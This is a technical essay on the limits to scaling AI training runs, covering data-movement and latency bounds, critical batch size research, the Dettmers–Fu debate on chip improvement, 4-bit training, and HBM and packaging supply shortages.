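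7.4 + 2 × (0.6 × chips per server + 5 × log₂(number of servers))

With tensor parallelism over 2,000 chips, each exchange would involve about 45 chips spread over 16 servers and take 50 microseconds, which would lower the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's full range for the limit was 2 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, or 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² if batches grow with model size. Epoch AI expected shortages of power and chips to limit runs to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, before latency became an obstacle.

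### Where utilisation starts to fall

Bandwidth causes trouble at much smaller sizes than latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that efficient scaling ends when MFU falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain. Their simulations put that point at these sizes:

| Chip | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
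| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The H100 does slightly worse than the older A100, although it is better in every respect. The reason is that its arithmetic improved more than its connections did. A server of eight H100s can do 3.2 times as many multiply-accumulates per second as a server of eight A100s, but its memory is only 2.2 times as fast and its network only twice as fast. To stay busy, it needs larger pieces of work. A simplified formula in the paper shows the effect:

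T = (1 / 960E) × (b × C × t / (L × d² × n))² multiply-accumulates

C is the server's arithmetic speed, d is the side length of the smallest square block of weights that keeps the server busy, and n is the smallest number of tokens the server can process at once without waiting for memory. From the A100 to the H100, d rises from 16,700 to 26,400 and n from about 400 to 590. Since d and n both rise in proportion to C, doubling C alone lowers T 16-fold. The faster chips would finish any given run at least as soon as before, but they would start to sit idle at a much smaller run size.

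The paper also simulates H100s with better connections:

| Hardware | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| H100 as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP | 1 × 10³² FLOP |
| Unlimited bandwidth between chips and a tenfold cut in latency | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP | 6 × 10³² FLOP |

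For dense models, lower latency alone gains a factor of 5 and NVLink everywhere a factor of 20, but together they gain a factor of 2,500. With slow links, chips spend their time waiting for data to arrive, so shorter delays hardly matter. With fast links, the delays are most of what remains. (The last two rows exceed the latency limit of 2 × 10³¹ because a tenfold cut in latency raises that limit 100-fold.)

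A tenfold cut in latency is probably the most that anything like current technology could achieve, since an exchange between chips would then take only several times as long as reading a chip's own DRAM. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, reports that latency had improved less since 2017 than any other measure of hardware performance.

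### Critical batch size

Larger batches would raise all of these limits, because they give each chip more work per update and reduce the number of updates. But developers can't enlarge batches indefinitely, because the extra tokens eventually improve the model very little.

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the direction in which the weights should move. More tokens make the estimate less noisy, but once it is accurate, more accuracy doesn't help. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that one update improves the loss by

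largest possible improvement / (1 + b_noise / b)

where b_noise measures how much the gradient varies between tokens. At a tenth of b_noise, an update achieves 9 per cent of the largest possible improvement. At b_noise it achieves 50 per cent, and at ten times b_noise 91 per cent. The first tenfold increase in the batch therefore makes each update 5.5 times as useful, and the second only 1.8 times. The critical batch size is the one at which b equals b_noise.

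Better models can use larger batches because their remaining errors are subtler, and it takes more text to detect which way to correct them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived the sixth-root growth in their baseline from this argument and the Chinchilla rule. They also tried a law from DeepSeek under which batches grow about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI tried a third law, based on measurements that Hanlin Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. The table shows the batch size each law implies for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the largest run that H100s could train efficiently under that law.

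| Law | Power of compute with which batches grow | Batch at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Efficient training ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17 | 27 million tokens | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.24 | 105 million tokens | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 0.33 | 530 million tokens | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The choice between these laws matters more than any hardware improvement in the simulations. The DeepSeek law raises the threshold by five orders of magnitude, to a training run that nobody could afford. Under similarly optimistic assumptions, the latency limit rises to about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run that large would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

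### Newer measurements of batch size

Research since 2024 favours the middle row. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained hundreds of small models for *Power Lines* (2025) and found that critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and hardly depends on model size. Under the Chinchilla rule, tokens grow with the square root of compute, so critical batch size grows with about the fourth root of compute, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues measured. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites the same conclusion, that the increase comes mostly from training on more tokens.

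DeepSeek's law may look steeper because it bases batch size on compute. Bergsma and colleagues found that the law gives sensible batch sizes for models of ordinary size, but that compute is the wrong variable to extrapolate from.

Critical batch size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. The pattern was much the same for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them during training. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter model needed 43 per cent fewer updates to reach a slightly lower loss than in its original run.

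Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP seem to tolerate larger batches than AdamW, the common version of Adam. AdamW scales the update to each weight separately. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the update across directions, so that a few strong ones don't dominate. SOAP also uses the structure of the matrix, but needs more memory. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and SOAP kept their quality at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse.

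In one test, Khona and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. With Muon, it scored 73.7 on the knowledge test MMLU at a batch of 25 million tokens, 74.8 at 50 million and 74.0 at 75 million. With AdamW, it scored 73.4 at 25 million. The middle row of the table requires a batch of about 100 million tokens. But the largest of these runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, 400,000 times less than the threshold these results would help to move. Khona and colleagues also did not measure the critical batch size itself.

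Optimisers are also hard to compare precisely. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon's critical batch size was comparable to or larger than AdamW's. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) points out that researchers often read the critical batch size off a bend in a graph, which may not be where returns start to diminish.

For sparse models, the evidence is less encouraging. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had no measurements, so they assumed that the critical batch size grows with the square root of E. In the latency formula, the growth in b² then exactly cancels the division by E. The assumption is plausible because an expert that receives one token in 64 processes a much smaller batch than the rest of the model. But Khona and colleagues note that the shared parts of the model still process the full batch, so a larger batch causes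 problems there.

At Ant Group, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, measured the effect in 1,800 training runs. The best batch size was proportional to

tokens^0.52 × (share of experts active)^−0.084

If one expert in 64 is active, the best batch size is only 1.4 times as large as for a dense model trained on the same number of tokens, whereas the square-root assumption would make it 8 times as large. If the critical batch size scales the same way, the latency limit for such a model is about 1/32 of what the 2024 assumption implies. The best and critical batch sizes are different quantities, though, so the true reduction could be smaller.

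Sparsity may also increase the number of updates. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that as sparsity increases, the best model for a fixed compute budget has more total parameters but fewer active ones. Fewer active parameters mean less arithmetic per token, so the same budget covers more tokens.

The Ant Group runs, which used Muon, support larger batches in general. For a test model with 12 billion parameters, their law gave a batch size of 5.8 million tokens. Two older laws, with their published coefficients, gave about 1.5 million. The older laws' settings for batch size and learning rate together led to a loss 0.7 to 0.9 per cent higher.

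### The three-year forecast

In 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the 400-fold increase would take closer to four years, so runs of that size would arrive around 2028.

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use to train their largest models, but the size of their data centres limits it. Colossus 2, with the arithmetic capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could perform 2 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 20 to 40 per cent utilisation. Extrapolating from earlier models gives a similar figure. If GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, fivefold growth a year would bring the largest runs to about 5 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. Several companies share Colossus 2, so the largest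 runs of 2026 probably used less than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is no more than a quarter of the threshold.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 6.5 million H100-equivalents to finish in three months at 40 per cent utilisation. Meta's Hyperion site, which is expected to have 3.7 million by January 2028, would take a little over five months.

By then, few developers will be using the hardware that the forecast assumed. If a whole rack counts as one large server, the simplified formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of rack-sized domains. Joining 72 chips instead of 8 makes C nine times as large without changing d or n, so the limit set by the outside network rises 81-fold. The links inside the rack set a second limit, and latency sets a third at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The table gives the lowest of the three limits for dense models, using the hardware figures from earlier sections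 and the same batch, depth and three-month run as before.

| Hardware | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic, 16-bit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers of 8 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| H100s with NVLink between all chips | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| GB300 racks of 72 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Vera Rubin racks of 72 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

These figures are optimistic. For H100s with NVLink everywhere, the simplified formula gives 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, five times the 4 × 10²⁹ from the full simulation. Comparisons between rows are more reliable, and they suggest that a rack of 72 chips already provides most of the benefit of unlimited NVLink. Racks still communicate over a slower network, but each rack can take on a piece of work large enough that the network doesn't delay it.

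Rubin does worse than GB300 at 8 bits for the same reason that the H100 did worse than the A100. Even so, every rack in the table stays efficient for training runs well beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Racks reduce latency much less. In Epoch AI's formula, replacing 8-chip servers with 72-chip racks shortens the 50-microsecond exchange only to about 42 microseconds. The largest gain in the simulations came from combining fast links with a tenfold cut in latency, and that combination is therefore still far off. But latency matters only for runs several hundred times larger than any in 2026, so the forecast of serious barriers around 2027 now looks too early.

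### What the model leaves out

Most of the omissions make the results too optimistic. In the model, chips never fail and never need to recalculate activations. Tokens divide evenly among the experts, and each goes to only one, whereas DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight. The model also leaves out the extra memory traffic of attention and congestion in the network.

The limits on data movement also assume unlimited data and money. Training a dense model at the latency limit would need 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Epoch AI estimated that between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens would be available by 2030, counting images, video and repeated use of the same data. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

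Other assumptions could make the limits too low. The number of layers comes from the models that DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla research, and DeepMind did not test whether larger models need to be that deep. If wide, shallow models work nearly as well, the limits rise by orders of magnitude. The analysis also assumes that every chip applies the same update at the same time. DiLoCo and similar methods relax that requirement, though the largest published tests are small. The analysis also leaves out reinforcement learning, whose rollouts can run on separate groups of chips that rarely need to communicate.

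### Lockwood's case against giant clusters

The limits would hardly matter if developers lost interest in larger runs. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) argued in May that this is already happening. Glenn Lockwood designed training clusters at Microsoft and now works for VAST, a data storage company. The essay began as an eight-minute conference talk, and Lockwood describes it as a mix of fact, extrapolation and opinion.

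Its main evidence is the model that OpenAI trained on a huge Microsoft cluster as the successor to GPT-4. Lockwood doesn't name it, but the dates fit GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, announced it would withdraw in April and shut down in July. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and Lockwood infers from this that it needed about 120 GPUs to answer a single prompt. OpenAI's first reasoning model, released a few months earlier, was much better received. Lockwood thinks OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older cluster, because the release dates were so close together and Microsoft hadn't mentioned a second giant cluster. On this account, companies are still building enormous sites mostly because they planned them in 2023 and had already spent the money.

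Lockwood also has data from a couple of dozen production training runs, which suggest that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models on medium-sized clusters for hours or days instead of huge models for months. Engineers dislike watching over a run around the clock for weeks, and an experiment does less damage if it fails on the first day.

This is useful evidence about ordinary training, but Lockwood doesn't say whose runs they were, and they may not include any from the leading developers. The argument about the reasoning model rests largely on what Microsoft and OpenAI did not announce. Reinforcement learning has since come to use many chips, with at least one job at xAI on the scale of 200,000 GPUs. It is also hard to explain the 660,000 GPUs that SpaceXAI is adding this year as the result of old plans. But final training runs account for a minority of the computing that developers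 pay for, so a giant site doesn't prove that anyone needs giant runs.

Lockwood does see one use for giant clusters, which is to train models faster. A model that takes a month to train on 10,000 GPUs would take three days on 100,000, because the developer can add more copies of the model. Whether this is true depends on the batch size.

If each copy keeps the same amount of work, the batch has to be ten times as large. Bergsma and colleagues give the data needed to reach a given loss as

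D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

where D_min is the amount needed with very small batches, B is the batch size and B_crit the critical batch size. The table applies this to a 30-day run that moves to ten times as many chips, assuming that they all work as efficiently as before.

| Original batch, as a share of the critical size | Extra data needed | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3.3 days |
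| 10% | 82% | 5.5 days |
| 50% | 300% | 12 days |
| 100% | 450% | 16.5 days |

The extra data also means extra chip-hours, so the cost is "a wash", as Lockwood puts it, only if the original batch was tiny. For the 100-billion-parameter example, trained on 10 trillion tokens with batches of 10 million, the measurements by Zhang and colleagues imply a critical batch size of roughly 115 million tokens. The original batch is about 9 per cent of that, and the run would take a little over five days and cost about 70 per cent more.

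A developer without the extra data gets a worse model. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed amount of text, a batch 32 times the best size raised the loss from 2.56 to 2.89, even after they retuned the training settings.

The alternative is to keep the batch the same size and give each copy a tenth of the tokens. In the H100 example, each copy would then have 8,000 tokens per update, well below the 20,000 needed to hide the all-reduce. At peak speed, the calculation for one update would shrink from 0.6 seconds to 0.06, but the all-reduce would still take 0.1. Even if the all-reduce overlapped with the whole backward pass, an update would take about 0.12 seconds. The cluster would be five times as fast instead of ten, and the month-long run would take six days.

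Both estimates leave out failures, which took at least a fifth of the time in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs. Muon and a gradual increase in batch size would help, since NVIDIA's researchers enlarged batches fourfold with little or no harm. Training smaller models on more text would help too. In the Cerebras experiments with large batches, a model with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter needed less time and compute than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. That fits the habits Lockwood observed, because a large cluster can quickly train a medium-sized model on plenty of data.

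## Whether the hardware gains will last

A developer who wants a larger training run can spend more or wait for chips that do more for the same money. Researchers disagree about how long waiting will keep working. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), by Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that chips have almost stopped improving. Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, replied within days that developers use only a small part of the capacity they already have. Fu also leads the team that writes chip programs at Together AI. The company sells access to GPUs and open models, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that better software can get more out of existing chips.

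### Dettmers's case

Dettmers starts with moving data, which takes more resources the further the data travels. Dettmers puts the increase at the square of the distance, though chip designers can make it closer to linear by placing amplifiers along the wires. An arithmetic operation takes about the same resources anywhere on the chip, and smaller transistors keep reducing that amount.

A chip's larger second- and third-level caches use the same technology as its small first-level cache, but they are slower because data must travel farther. A cache with four times the capacity covers four times the area, so its data lie about twice as far away on average. Shrinking transistors therefore helps arithmetic more than memory, and Dettmers says that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Manufacturers could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, nearly 600 times Rubin's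 8-bit speed, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

Dettmers argues that GPU performance relative to cost peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on features that help only once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction), HBM, a unit that copies blocks of data without tying up the arithmetic processors, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. After that, he sees only trade-offs, in which a format saves memory but slows the arithmetic, or the reverse. Racks can still improve, mainly at moving key-value caches, but he expects those gains to run out in "maybe 2026, maybe 2027".

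The argument matters for training because models need exponentially more compute to keep improving steadily. Dettmers says developers' costs used to rise only about linearly because chips also improved exponentially. If chips no longer improve, costs have to rise exponentially, which leaves one or two more years of scaling. Dettmers still expects faster HBM and cheaper packaging, and calls the current building boom reasonable because so many people use the models.

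Dettmers had already acted on part of this view. In a later essay, *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he recalls giving up research on narrow number formats in August 2024, partly because its returns were diminishing.

### Fu's reply

According to the summary of Fu's essay *Yes, AGI Can Happen* in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the physical constraints are real but thinks today's systems are far from reaching them. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak speed, and text generation often reaches less than 10 per cent. Training in 4 bits would add to the gains from using chips more fully. Fu also says models lag behind hardware, because the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones had hardly begun to contribute.

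In January, the two discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). They agreed more about using AI than about its hardware. Both recommended coding agents, and Fu said agents were already good enough to help write GPU kernels. This matters to the dispute because utilisation is low partly for lack of good kernels, which take experts a long time to write.

Dettmers mostly discusses peak speed per dollar, while Fu discusses the share of the peak that developers use, so both could be right. But even tripling utilisation would equal only about eight months of growth in training compute, so if Dettmers is right about chips, Fu's gains would postpone the problem.

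### Performance per dollar since 2018

Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar grew 49 per cent a year from early 2023 to late 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. To calculate this, it multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format, divides by the price, and averages over all the chips sold in a quarter. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits therefore scores no higher.

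Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, when most buyers were still choosing the H100, and then rose to roughly 100 per cent a year as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation (the B200, GB200 and GB300) took over. Someone looking only at the first half of the period could reasonably have thought that progress had stopped. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for individual chips, in constant dollars.

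| Chip and date of sale | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| A100, late 2023 | 0.65 |
| H100 or H200, early 2023 | 0.80 |
| H100 or H200, late 2025 | 1.00 |
| GB200, late 2025 | 1.76 |
| GB300, late 2025 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2, late 2025 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e, late 2025 | 5.88 |

Google's and Amazon's chips look so good on performance per dollar partly because Epoch AI counts what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include a large profit. The H100's performance per dollar improved without any change to the chip, because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation lowered the real price further.

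Epoch AI finds that the GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016. The gain over those nine years also averages 49 per cent a year. The claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 is therefore wrong if taken literally.

Some of the measured growth seems to come from lower precision. The GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which makes its score 1.5 times as high, and Epoch AI's figure for the chip seems to use the 4-bit speed. The GB300 made up more than half of spending in late 2025. Counting it at 8 bits would lower the last quarter's average by 18 per cent and reduce growth since the first quarter from about 40 per cent a year to about 30.

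A stricter test leaves out narrow formats. The V100 of 2017 already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and HBM, half of the features on Dettmers's list. At 16 bits, the GB300 is 20 times as fast as the V100. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that launch prices doubled about every five years. At that rate, the GB300 would cost three times as much as the V100. Speed per dollar would then have grown almost sevenfold in eight years, or about 27 per cent a year, which is well below 49 per cent but far from zero.

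Some of that growth came from using more silicon. Blackwell chips use almost the same manufacturing process as the H100 but join two dies in one package, and each die is only 14 to 26 per cent faster at 16 bits than the H100's single die. This is close to what Dettmers describes. But smaller transistors still help. Rubin, which uses a smaller 3-nanometre process, is 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 at 16 bits with the same number of main dies.

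The long-run trends also support Dettmers's premise about data movement. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. The paper's data end in 2025, before HBM4 sharply raised bandwidth.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace to price. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* puts the H100 at 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt at 16 bits. The B200 reaches about 2.25 × 10¹² at its rated 1,000 watts. That is a 1.6-fold gain in two years, compared with the almost twofold gain expected from a trend of 40% a year.

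Dettmers's account of costs fits the evidence less well. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 5-fold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, so costs were rising exponentially even while chips improved. Better value for money and longer runs on the same chips together explain only the remaining factor of 1.4, so the growth depends much more on spending than on better chips. If chips stopped improving and spending kept growing at the same rate, growth in training compute would slow, but it could still be about 3.5-fold a year.

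### What 4-bit training has delivered

NVIDIA had already shown that 4-bit training could work when Fu wrote that it was still to come. In *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that pretraining Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.9 times as fast with NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, as with 8-bit training.

Part of that gain probably came from using a newer chip. In MLPerf, GB300s that apparently used 4-bit arithmetic were also 1.9 times as fast on this model as GB200s using 8-bit, but at most 1.6 times as fast when both chips seem to have used 4-bit. If these are the measurements behind that gain, switching to 4-bit may have made the older chip only about 1.2 times as fast. In another NVIDIA run, described earlier, mixing 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic added almost no speed.

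NVIDIA's 2025 paper on pretraining with NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, compared 4-bit and 8-bit training of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The loss in 4-bit training stayed within 1 per cent of the loss in 8-bit training for most of the run and ended a little over 1.5 per cent higher. Both versions scored 62.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

A small gap in loss can still take a lot of compute to close. The same paper compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, an industry standard with coarser scale factors, which must be powers of two and each cover 32 numbers instead of 16. MXFP4's loss was about one percentage point worse, and it needed 36 per cent more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate, a gap of 1.5 per cent would take almost 60 per cent more tokens to close, which would cancel most of a 1.9-fold gain in speed. This is a rough comparison between models of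 different sizes. NVIDIA also found that switching to 16 bits near the end of training removed most of the gap, and the equal test scores suggest that users might not notice the rest.

Other developers use 4 bits mainly to make finished models smaller. Huang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek trained the experts of DeepSeek-V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, to work with 4-bit weights. OpenAI did the same for the experts in gpt-oss, which hold more than 90 per cent of its parameters, so the 120-billion-parameter version fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Both used quantisation-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to the rounding. The 4-bit weights save memory and bandwidth when the model generates text, including during reinforcement learning, but they do not necessarily speed up the training calculations.

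Attention is harder to move to 4 bits than the weight multiplications. The softmax produces shares between 0 and 1, most of them close to 0, where a 4-bit format can represent few values. SageAttention3, a 4-bit attention program, first scales each row of shares to fill the available range. This raises the similarity to the exact result from 93.3 to 99.5 per cent. Even so, Huang and colleagues consider 4-bit attention riskier for accuracy than 4-bit multiplication, and still a research problem.

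These results support Fu's view that developers had more to gain from 4 bits, and also Dettmers's view that they can gain it only once. A developer that raised utilisation from 20 to 50 per cent of the 8-bit peak and then got the full factor of 1.9 from 4-bit training would train 4.75 times as fast. That would be very valuable to anyone with a fixed budget, but it is about half of the "next order of magnitude" that Together AI expects. Training compute is growing 5-fold a year, so the speedup equals just under a year of growth.

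### Chips and models of 2026

Fu's point about lagging models has become more convincing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the B300 came to account for most of the computing capacity NVIDIA sold, as Blackwell largely replaced the H100 and H200. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had only recently started shipping the next generation, Rubin, by late October 2026, and had recorded no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July. Rubin therefore contributed almost nothing to the models released in 2026.

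Progress in models also did not level off after Google's Gemini release of late 2025, though Dettmers had suggested it might. The frontier score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year. Researchers also use the models more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April.

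This is good evidence against a plateau in AI, but weaker evidence about hardware's role. The faster progress began with a new training method, while developers were still using mostly H100s. A developer with the same chips and better methods would also have moved up the index.

It is too early to judge the prediction that rack-level gains will run out by 2027. Vera Rubin racks have faster links but no more chips than the previous generation, but NVIDIA still plans much larger groups of chips.

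### Which gains can be repeated

Narrower number formats have the clearest limit. A 4-bit number can express fifteen different values, a 2-bit number at most four, and a 1-bit number two. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible. Numbers can be stored in slightly fewer bits than chips can calculate with. Huang and colleagues cite methods that store a language model's key-value cache at about 3 bits per number and a video model's at 2. The chip has to convert these numbers to a wider format before calculating with them, so the methods save memory and bandwidth but don't speed up the multiplications.

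Tensor cores also bring a one-time gain by moving matrix multiplication into dedicated circuits, but manufacturers can still fit in more of these circuits whenever transistors shrink.

Unlike the one-time gains, HBM has kept improving since its introduction. Makers have added layers, wires and speed in every generation, and Dettmers expects them to continue. The height of the stack and the length of the chip's edge make each further step harder, but neither sets a fixed limit like the one-bit minimum for numerical precision.

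Manufacturers can also keep adding dies to each package. This raises speed more than performance per dollar, because two dies cost about twice as much to make as one. The benefit comes mostly from the connection between the dies, since data move much faster within a package than between packages.

Optical links could enlarge the group of chips that share fast connections. Copper cables carry signals at NVLink speeds over only a metre or two, which is one reason NVIDIA has so far kept each of these groups within a single rack. Light in a fibre can cross a whole building. Converting signals to light and back takes extra power and expensive parts, so manufacturers are trying to move the conversion into the chip's package. Designers can add fibres or colours of light to increase bandwidth, though each one adds to the cost.

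Buyers could also gain from lower profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers more than twice the performance per dollar of the average chip sold in late 2025, largely because Google does not pay NVIDIA's margin. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that NVIDIA's lead over other makers is narrowing, which may put pressure on its prices. This would be a one-time gain, though, because shrinking margins can't keep lowering prices once they reach zero.

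### Memory and packaging limit the supply of chips

Better designs help developers only if factories can make enough chips. An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the arithmetic, as well as HBM and advanced packaging to join the two. The main packaging process is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. They already used almost all the packaging and HBM, so making more chips required new production capacity.

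Packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how memory then became the bottleneck. American export controls cut off Chinese buyers, who had been stocking up. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024. But American demand grew by more than the supply this freed, partly because each chip now carries more memory. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using nearly all the world's HBM, and NVIDIA's share had risen from about 45 per cent in early 2024 to more than 75 per cent.

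Memory has also become the main cost of making a chip. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for all the AI chips made for the four designers.

| Share of component cost | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 9–10% |

The 63 per cent figure could be anywhere from 54 to 73 per cent if all the cost estimates are wrong at once. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

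These figures are the best support for Dettmers's view of the physics. Nearly four-fifths of the money goes on memory and the packaging that connects it to the logic, and only about an eighth on the dies that calculate, so faster arithmetic costs little compared with keeping it supplied with data.

The shortage has continued through 2026. HBM prices jumped early in the year, according to Epoch AI, and by May the three makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had effectively sold out. Epoch AI expected the bottleneck to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. In November, Epoch AI said demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Its price-performance series ends in 2025, so it does not show how far the rise in memory prices has offset the improvements in newer chips.

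Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years and a new factory takes four to five. Those estimates are for logic chips, but if memory factories take as long, money committed in 2026 will bring little extra HBM before 2028. By then, logic chips may be scarce too, because Rubin and other new AI chips compete with phone and PC chips for the same 3-nanometre capacity.

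### Why chip output cannot keep up with training runs

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may have slowed a little further recently, but Epoch AI finds that the change is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The computing power sold can also jump when a new generation of chips arrives. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's TPUs than in the second, and because the new ones were faster, their combined computing power doubled.

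The 2.5-fold growth already depends on better chips. Average CoWoS packaging capacity about doubled from 2024 to 2025, while the computing power of newly installed chips grew 2.7-fold. The difference, a factor of about 1.3, came mostly from more computing power per packaged wafer. If chips stopped improving, as Dettmers predicts, the output of computing power could grow only as fast as factories expand.

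Training compute has grown 5-fold a year, twice as fast as chip output. It can outpace chip output for a while because the largest run uses only a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the total will reach about 53 million. A run that used all of Colossus 2, the largest site, would use the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, or about 3 per cent of that total.

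If runs stay at three months and the two growth rates continue, that share doubles every year. A single run would need about 11 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2028, 45 per cent in 2030 and 90 per cent in 2031, and the next doubling would require more chips than exist. Extending runs from three months to nine would delay this limit by about a year and a half. In practice the limit would come sooner, since other developers and more than a billion users need chips too.

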